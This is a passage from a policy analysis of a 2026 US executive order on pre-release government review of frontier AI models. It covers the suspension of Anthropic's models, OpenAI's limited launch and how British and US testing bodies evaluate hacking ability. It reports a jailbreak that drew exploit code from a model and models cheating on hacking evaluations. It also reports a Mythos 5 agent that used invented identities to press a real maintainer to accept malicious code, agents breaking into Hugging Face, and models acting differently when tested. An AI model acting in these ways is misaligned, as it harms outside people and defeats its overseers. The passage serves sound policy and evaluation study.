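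Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, supported the policy but accused the administration of having "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The White House, anxious to avoid that comparison, posted on social media on the day of signing, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and argued that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

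CSIS doubted that much would change in practice. Most major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mainly extended this testing to more agencies. But those agreements did not provide for jointly choosing trusted partners, a power the government had so far exercised informally over Mythos.

### If developers decline

The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short. DeBlanc-Knowles could easily imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of waiting for a federal process.

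Ferren expected the leading American companies to join anyway, if only to avoid stricter rules. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies that stay out may also be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology adds that a company loses less by submitting to review if its rivals do the same. Cooper and colleagues say that a developer would face criticism if it had refused testing and its model later harmed national security.

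These incentives are strong for a company like OpenAI or Google, which sells to the government and has a reputation to protect, but weak for a foreign developer. Ropes & Gray notes that submitting a model to an American signals intelligence agency may raise security concerns in the developer's home country. According to Ferren, researchers have also reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The scheme may therefore cover most leading American models but miss the models that attackers can obtain most easily.

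### One agency as standard-setter and judge

In the Federation of American Scientists paper, Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction" but feared that the government could use the NSA director's discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

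The director must consult other officials, and a designation does not oblige a company to do anything. If the NSA wrongly designates Tern, Larkfield can ignore the decision. These limits offer less protection against the opposite mistake, because a dangerous model that the NSA wrongly clears goes to users without the 30-day review. Officials could also disadvantage a company that wants to take part, for example by leaving its application until last.

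Liu's solution is to bring in federally funded research and development centres. These are organisations that do long-term technical work for the government under agreements that restrict what they can do for anyone else. Liu names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
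- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

Under Liu's proposal, the Defense Department would designate qualified centres as third-party assessors, and federal agencies with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu models this on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving the cloud services it uses. The extra step would take time and money, but the centres already have defence contracts, technical staff and secure facilities.

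This proposal would keep the benchmark secret while letting someone outside the NSA check it. It would also avoid the main weakness of audits that developers pay for, because the centres do not depend on AI companies for income. But they depend on the government, and the NSA is part of the department that would designate them. They could probably catch a technical error, but would be poorly placed to resist a decision their sponsor wanted for political reasons. An assessor with no government funding would be freer to object, though it might have trouble getting the clearances and paying for the work.

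### Choosing the trusted partners

A&O Shearman points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Being chosen could be worth a lot of money. A bank with early access can repair its systems before a competitor knows what to look for, and a security company can build products around the new model. Ropes & Gray warns of a tiered system in which some companies regularly receive the most capable models first.

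One argument for the omission is that the best partners depend on the model, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. A model that is unusually good at attacking industrial equipment should go to utilities and their suppliers, while one that finds flaws in payment systems should go to banks. The order also did not replace an open process with a closed one, since Anthropic had chosen the first Mythos partners itself.

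But agencies could publish general criteria for choosing partners without naming the partners for each model. Liu proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on an organisation's function. This seems unlikely to reveal any secrets, and rejected companies would at least know what they had to show.

Such criteria would also have to deal with organisations that need help but cannot easily use a frontier model. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that many hospitals have tight budgets and small security teams, so access alone will not make them safer. Early access will go mostly to large companies if the criteria favour technical skill. If they favour need, someone will have to pay for the staff and tools that rural hospitals and local utilities lack.

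### From voluntary to expected

Ropes & Gray argues that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, its terms tend to become the standard for judging every company. Firms that stay out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. Arnold & Porter notes that the order doesn't specify consequences for not taking part, which leaves agencies room to create incentives, such as later making the scheme's standards a condition of government contracts. NetChoice, the trade association that had attacked the 2023 order, expected Trump to regulate lightly but worried about his successors, according to MLex's *NetChoice warns future presidents could distort Trump cyber AI order* (2026).

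The administration can answer that section 3(c) bars anyone from interpreting the scheme as a licensing system. That protects a developer if an official claims the order lets the government block a release, but customers, insurers and federal buyers can still ask why a company skipped the review.

This pressure would also reduce the gaps that worry the Congressional Research Service, since more developers would take part. People who want every powerful model tested may therefore welcome the pressure that Ropes & Gray warns its clients about. The companies' complaint is strongest where the rules are secret, because developers cannot easily prepare for rules they are not allowed to read. A later president could delete section 3(c) and keep the NSA's benchmark, but would still need statutory authority to make developers submit to it.

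## The order in practice, June to September 2026

The agencies had until 1 August to build the voluntary scheme, but before then the government intervened in two major releases case by case. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, it restricted access to two Anthropic models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its newest model at the government's request. Officials presented the scheme to companies in August.

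### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending software.

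Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, attributes the directive to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that had surveyed developers under the 2023 order.

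Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The directive about foreigners therefore also cut off Americans, including the organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their own software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they need to check nationality. A company able to check might keep serving Americans under a similar directive.

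The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic understood the technique as essentially asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws.

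Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several of these models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. The comparison comes from the company with the most to lose, and a cautious official could still have worried that a jailbreak that worked on a small task would lead to one that worked on a larger one. But the government made neither that argument nor any other in its letter.

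Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to the evidence and procedure behind it. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a general rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

### How the models returned

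On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

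In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the department had suspended a model whose original safeguards its own testing centre rated highly. The department may have acted before CAISI had finished its tests, since Fable 5 had been out for only three days.

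Not all users regained access to Mythos 5 at once. On 30 June Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government on access for its remaining American and foreign partners. Officials therefore still had a say in who could use the model after the formal controls ended, much as they had with the first Mythos model in the spring.

The dispute also exposed the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, based on four questions:

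- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find the technique?

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, because asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. The draft is meant to help developers decide how urgently to respond. It does not set a score at which a government should suspend a model, which was the point in dispute in June.

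### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to all its customers on 26 June. Instead, about 20 partners received it that day, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, and that the government had asked for a limited start.

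Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing the partners. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. But according to a report by The Information, cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

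The Commerce Department cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release on 8 July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). OpenAI launched the model the next day, 13 days after the partners got access. The sequence matched the one in the June order, but the order does not provide for anyone to clear a public release.

### Whether the review is voluntary

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these interventions amount to licensing without a law. In Conner's view, the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks later in response. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, since OpenAI had supported a voluntary scheme before the order was signed and had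 other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

His claim that the administration punishes companies for refusing its requests fits the Anthropic case less well, because Anthropic had not refused a review. In the weeks before launch, it had worked with the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. The case shows that cooperating before a release does not protect a developer afterwards.

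A developer can decline the review, but the Commerce Department can still restrict its model under export powers that do not depend on the order. Jessica Ji of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, told Yicai that this makes the arrangement a "soft compliance" system, because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. No developer is publicly known to have refused.

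*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the two companies most affected were unhappy with what they saw as an inconsistent approach to reviews. By the start of July, the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with developers, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026).

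### What the agencies delivered by each deadline

The order set two main deadlines. Most of the defensive tasks in section 2, from protecting military networks to setting up the clearinghouse, were due on 2 July. A week later, the Congressional Research Service listed these tasks but did not report whether the agencies had finished any. Anthropic had promised on 30 June to take part in the clearinghouse, so it expected one to be set up, but the promise does not show that one was running. Work on military and intelligence networks would leave little public evidence in any case.

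The classified benchmark, the voluntary framework and an expansion of government hiring of cybersecurity specialists were all due on 1 August. A White House official told Semafor that the framework was on time. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials went through it with companies at the White House. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, calls the text at that meeting a draft and is unsure whether it was finished. Later reporting treats it as final.

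It is harder to establish whether the benchmark was ready, because it is classified and the officials' public confirmation concerned the framework, not the benchmark. The framework can operate without a finished benchmark only if somebody decides by other means which models it covers. What companies heard in August suggests that somebody may have done so.

### What is known of the framework

Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026). Under the framework, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. Companies received no clear definition of the last two conditions.

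The framework's definition differs from the order's, under which a model qualifies by passing a classified threshold for cyber capability. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, so the framework may be broader, or the phrase may be an unclassified stand-in for the cyber threshold. A company whose new model is excellent at virology and second-best at hacking could not tell from this definition whether to submit it. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean".

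Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Results from testing a nearly finished model apply to what the public will use, but testing that late leaves less time to fix problems, because the developer will probably have a launch date in mind.

During the review, which can last up to 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, a company's staff could lose much of their access to its best model for a month. That would partly answer critics who wanted the scheme to address models that companies use internally before release. But if companies submit only nearly finished models,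 their staff may already have been using them for months.

Two other gaps concern the trusted partners and what happens when something goes wrong. Nobody outside the process knew who would get early access, or whether foreign governments could qualify. Axios asked the European Union, which declined to comment, and the British government, which did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

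Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that the framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that advanced models cause before release. The gap became more obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing that summer. A review that starts 30 days before release would do little about an accident months earlier. Axios found that existing state laws did not cover such incidents either, while the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

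### The exemption for open models

The framework excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption the day after the meeting. The exemption may not last, since officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

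TechCentral.ie suggests that the exemption was meant to help the United States compete with China. American developers of open models would otherwise face a delay that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI do not face. Nolan points out that the exemption also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because it ran on computers the company controlled, but a directive to a developer cannot remove copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Review before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones.

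Some companies that make open models were unhappy to be left out, and told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, while the country still lacked a predictable process set by statute.

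### Who joined, and which models the government reviewed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended the meeting on 4 August. Nolan reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement, but no signed text or official list of participants is public. Yicai counted more than ten companies at the meeting, and Forlini mentions several smaller ones, but a source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. Neither Fortune article names xAI, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May.

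Statements by developers link three releases in the order's first two months with some form of government review.

| Developer and model | Release | Government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, then restricted both models from 12 to 30 June |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | 26 June to about 20 partners, 9 July to the public | Saw the plans and capabilities in advance, and asked for the limited start |
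| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | July | Had access before release, as Google announced on 21 July |

All three reviews came before the framework was ready, so they are better evidence of what officials were already doing than of how the finished scheme works. Semafor had expected the framework to resemble these reviews, and Anthropic's promises of 30 June also suggest a resemblance. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to the models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work alongside the evaluators.

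Later reviews are harder to trace because the order does not require developers or agencies to announce them, and a company may prefer not to disclose that its model raised concerns at the NSA. By early September, OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. The framework was designed for models of this kind, but Axios, which reported that Astra had reached the threshold, did not establish whether the government had reviewed it under the framework.

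### Why the framework stayed secret

Companies saw a draft of the framework and sent back changes. When officials presented the final text in August, they did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even participating companies were largely relying on memory, according to Axios. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that the administration also told companies it would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

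CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The White House had not explained why, and it did not respond when Semafor asked. The order classifies the benchmark but does not specify whether the framework should be public. A day before the CBS report, an official told Axios only that the White House was still working with industry on "the implementation of the framework". There is no sign that the White House has published the text since. The Federation of American Scientists was still asking for public criteria for trusted partners in a paper of 9 October.

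The administration has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which kinds of hacking the government finds hardest to stop. These reasons are much weaker for the framework's other rules, such as how to apply, how long a review lasts and what happens to a company's trade secrets. The administration could publish those rules and still keep the tests classified.

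Secrecy may also reduce participation. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that were not at the meeting might stay out of the scheme because they did not know enough about it. Joining is riskier for a start-up that has one promising model and has not seen the rules than for Google, which had a chance to comment on them.

Critics with quite different politics objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed the creation of CAISI in 2025, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Five Democratic senators had written to the White House before the meeting to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and on what basis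 it had restricted Anthropic's.

Conner gave a more political example, in which an administration with secret rules could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee without anyone outside knowing. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but published criteria would make it easier to detect and would help an honest administration rebut the accusation.

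### The NSA, CAISI and the June memorandum

Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the NSA's classified procedure for designating models with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public. In August companies heard that officials from several offices would join the NSA in reviewing models. Yicai reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together, and that the White House had put no single department or official in charge.

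In the cases from June and July, the Commerce Department did most of the visible work. It restricted Anthropic's models, CAISI tested their safeguards, and the department cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release. The NSA may have done as much or more in secret. A natural division would give CAISI the unclassified tests, which Lutnick had assigned to it in 2025, and leave the classified hacking benchmark to the NSA. But companies still told Axios in September that they did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. It is also unclear who would settle a disagreement between CAISI and the NSA about a model.

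On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a directive to the defence and intelligence agencies on adopting AI. The Congressional Research Service quotes its instruction to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Any system these agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must operate within the law. An agency would need some way to test whether a model meets that standard, though the requirement applies to the government's use of a model, not to its sale to the public.

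The memorandum also directs the secretaries of defence and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA (through its AI Security Center) to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could include joint testing and research. These agencies could therefore work with developers to test models outside the 30-day review, and on subjects other than hacking.

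The memorandum adds to the NSA's conflict of interest, because the agency that designates dangerous models now belongs to a group instructed to obtain the best models for its members' use. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to give that job to civilians, argued that AI oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

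## What outside testers can learn before a release

The NSA's benchmark is classified, so most public evidence on what a government tester can find in a few weeks comes from two civilian bodies. CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published tests of leading American models, including some it received before release.

### How an evaluation works

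An evaluation starts with a threat, a specific harm that someone might cause with the model's help. "Cyberattacks" is too broad to test, but an evaluator can test whether a model could take over a small company's network on its own. That question was central to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covered the model Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026.

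The evaluator then needs tasks that resemble the threat. Some evaluators borrow them. CAISI (2026) took 285 hacking challenges from a platform run by Arizona State University for its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave Mythos Preview "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and "cyber ranges", in which it had to carry out a long attack on a simulated network. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

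Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model. AISI explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The model could read and write up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at a range. AISI had the model attempt The Last Ones ten times, since a model that fails once may succeed the next time.

Testers can interpret a model's scores by comparing them with those of older models and of people. Before April 2025, no model had completed an expert-level challenge. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at such challenges. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it did in three of ten attempts. On average, it completed 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

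Mythos Preview did not finish the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the network's ordinary office IT systems, so testers learned little about how well it could attack the equipment itself.

Evaluators also have to check how a model reached its answers, because a tester who counts only correct answers could mistake cheating for skill. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

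AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had a way in. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences, because the test ranges had no human defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

To test safeguards, testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

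An outside evaluator tells the developer what it found so that the developer can fix faults before others discover them. How much the evaluator can find depends on its access. AISI credited Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it tools and safeguard details that they had not made public.

### Results for American models

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models jointly. That spring, the best models could barely complete hacking tasks meant for beginners. Britain's AISI and what was then the US AI Safety Institute published a joint pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

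To measure progress since then, AISI estimates how long a human expert would take over each of its shorter hacking tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, a rate of about sixfold a year. In November 2025 AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold a year.

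Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not say by how much, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The estimated lengths of those six tasks are also uncertain, because AISI had few timings of people doing them.

AISI's ranges remained difficult for models a little longer. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. In late 2026 SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten AISI's most difficult range. The June 2026 order directs agencies to "develop and maintain" their benchmark. AISI's experience suggests that maintaining it will take continual work, since a test that distinguishes between models in April may no longer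 do so by autumn.

Private testers have reached more qualified conclusions about the same family of models. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at the company's individual tasks in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. The model succeeded 52% of the time on tasks that involved evading detection, compared with 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not broken into fully hardened targets.

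### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions planted in their work, for example by sending phishing emails.

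Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates". A testing body deserves some suspicion when its superiors want a particular answer, but CAISI's later results were less favorable to American models. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

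That evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI borrowed a statistical method from school examinations, in which each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI uses the test results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and 200 extra points of ability roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time. A single score doesn't show how the gap varies by subject. The two models were almost level in mathematics, but GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the hacking challenges and DeepSeek's model an estimated 32%.

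CAISI (2026) then assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and asked it to build attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so their scores do not measure what an ordinary customer could do with them.

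Kimi K3 also attempted The Last Ones.

| Model | Results published | Attempts that finished The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

Three months after a model first completed this attack, a model that its developer planned to let anyone download had also completed it, though less reliably. AISI estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Early access under the June order therefore gives banks and utilities a limited time to fix their systems before attackers can download a comparable model.

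### What developers changed

In 2025 work with NIST revealed two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's systems, CyberScoop reported. A skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer that an AI agent was using and to impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. Researchers got past those protections by combining the flaws with a known method of hijacking agents.

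Developers can also reuse old findings. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested the model for jailbreaks internally and externally, made fixes, and checked that it resisted jailbreaks from earlier rounds, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic trained its new classifier for Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak.

In all these cases, the developer repaired a safeguard or the software around the model. A month may be long enough for that. If testers object to the model's underlying abilities, the problem is harder to fix, because the developer may have to retrain the model or restrict who can use it.

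### Whether 30 days is enough

CAISI's record suggests that a month is enough for a useful first assessment. It finished its work on GLM-5.2 in 22 days and published the joint results on Kimi K3 a week after the model's release. But the Kimi K3 assessment was preliminary. Moonshot AI's hosting arrangements limited the tests the two institutes could run, and CAISI had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

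Quick tests can miss rare successes. If a model can finish The Last Ones in 10% of attempts, an evaluator who runs ten independent attempts has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing them all fail. The evaluator would need 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Evaluators can run attempts at the same time, so the number they can run depends mostly on computing power and staff.

The limit on tokens matters even more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that no model could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that the best models could complete from about two hours to 14. If the NSA set its threshold at eight-hour tasks, the same model would fall below it with the smaller limit and pass it with the larger one. What the threshold measures therefore depends on the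 token limit, which an evaluator in a hurry will tend to set too low.

Longer tasks need even more tokens. AISI roughly estimates that a task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, and one that takes a week needs billions. A model may have to do much of that work in sequence, so extra computers would not always help. A month could be too short to test attacks of this length, although better methods of predicting the results of high-token tests from low-token ones might reduce the problem.

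The version testers receive can also become outdated. A later version of Mythos Preview had twice as many successes on The Last Ones as an earlier one, which supports the officials' request for models close to release. If a developer submits an earlier version, a short second test of the final one would help, and the order allows this within the 30 days if the developer agrees.

### What a hacking benchmark misses

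Biology is the clearest omission. AISI has given the same biology and chemistry questions to models and to people with doctorates or equivalent experience. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By December 2025, leading models had far surpassed them in biology and were catching up quickly in chemistry. A model that answers these questions well may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work, so AISI also tests whether models can write procedures and troubleshoot experiments.

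The June order's threshold does not cover these skills, which leaves them to CAISI. The centre's remit still includes biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. NIST's methods for measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone, are still unsettled, and NIST says it is taking public comments on draft guidance until February 2027.

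Testers also learn little from hacking scores about whether a model stays within its instructions. In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with several models, which had internet access so they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

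In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the exercise within about an hour of an alert from its security monitoring and found no evidence of real harm.

A benchmark that records only whether the model solved the challenge would have missed this behaviour. AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from the incident, because it had switched off the developers' filters and, in some runs, had wrongly led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. It was also unsure how far the agent knew that its targets were real. Even so, some agents broke the limits when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

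GPT-6 Astra shows why developers' own tests may not settle whether a model is safe. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the new model as better aligned. Twenty-five days after the model's release, AISI reported that in simulations Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, since ordinary coding gives a model fewer opportunities to misbehave than a test built around an attack. Models may also behave differently when tested. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examined how oversight could weaken as models become more capable.

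A test shortly before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. It also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. OpenAI ran and judged these checks itself. To have the same chance of preventing an accident, an outside evaluator would have to start before internal use began. Under the June order, developers can request an assessment that early but are not expected to.

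### What secrecy protects and costs

DeepSeek's results are good evidence for keeping test questions private. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro seemed about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's wider set, which included unpublished tasks, it was closer to an American model released eight months earlier. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that suited its model, or the model may have learned from material resembling them, and private tasks protect against both problems.

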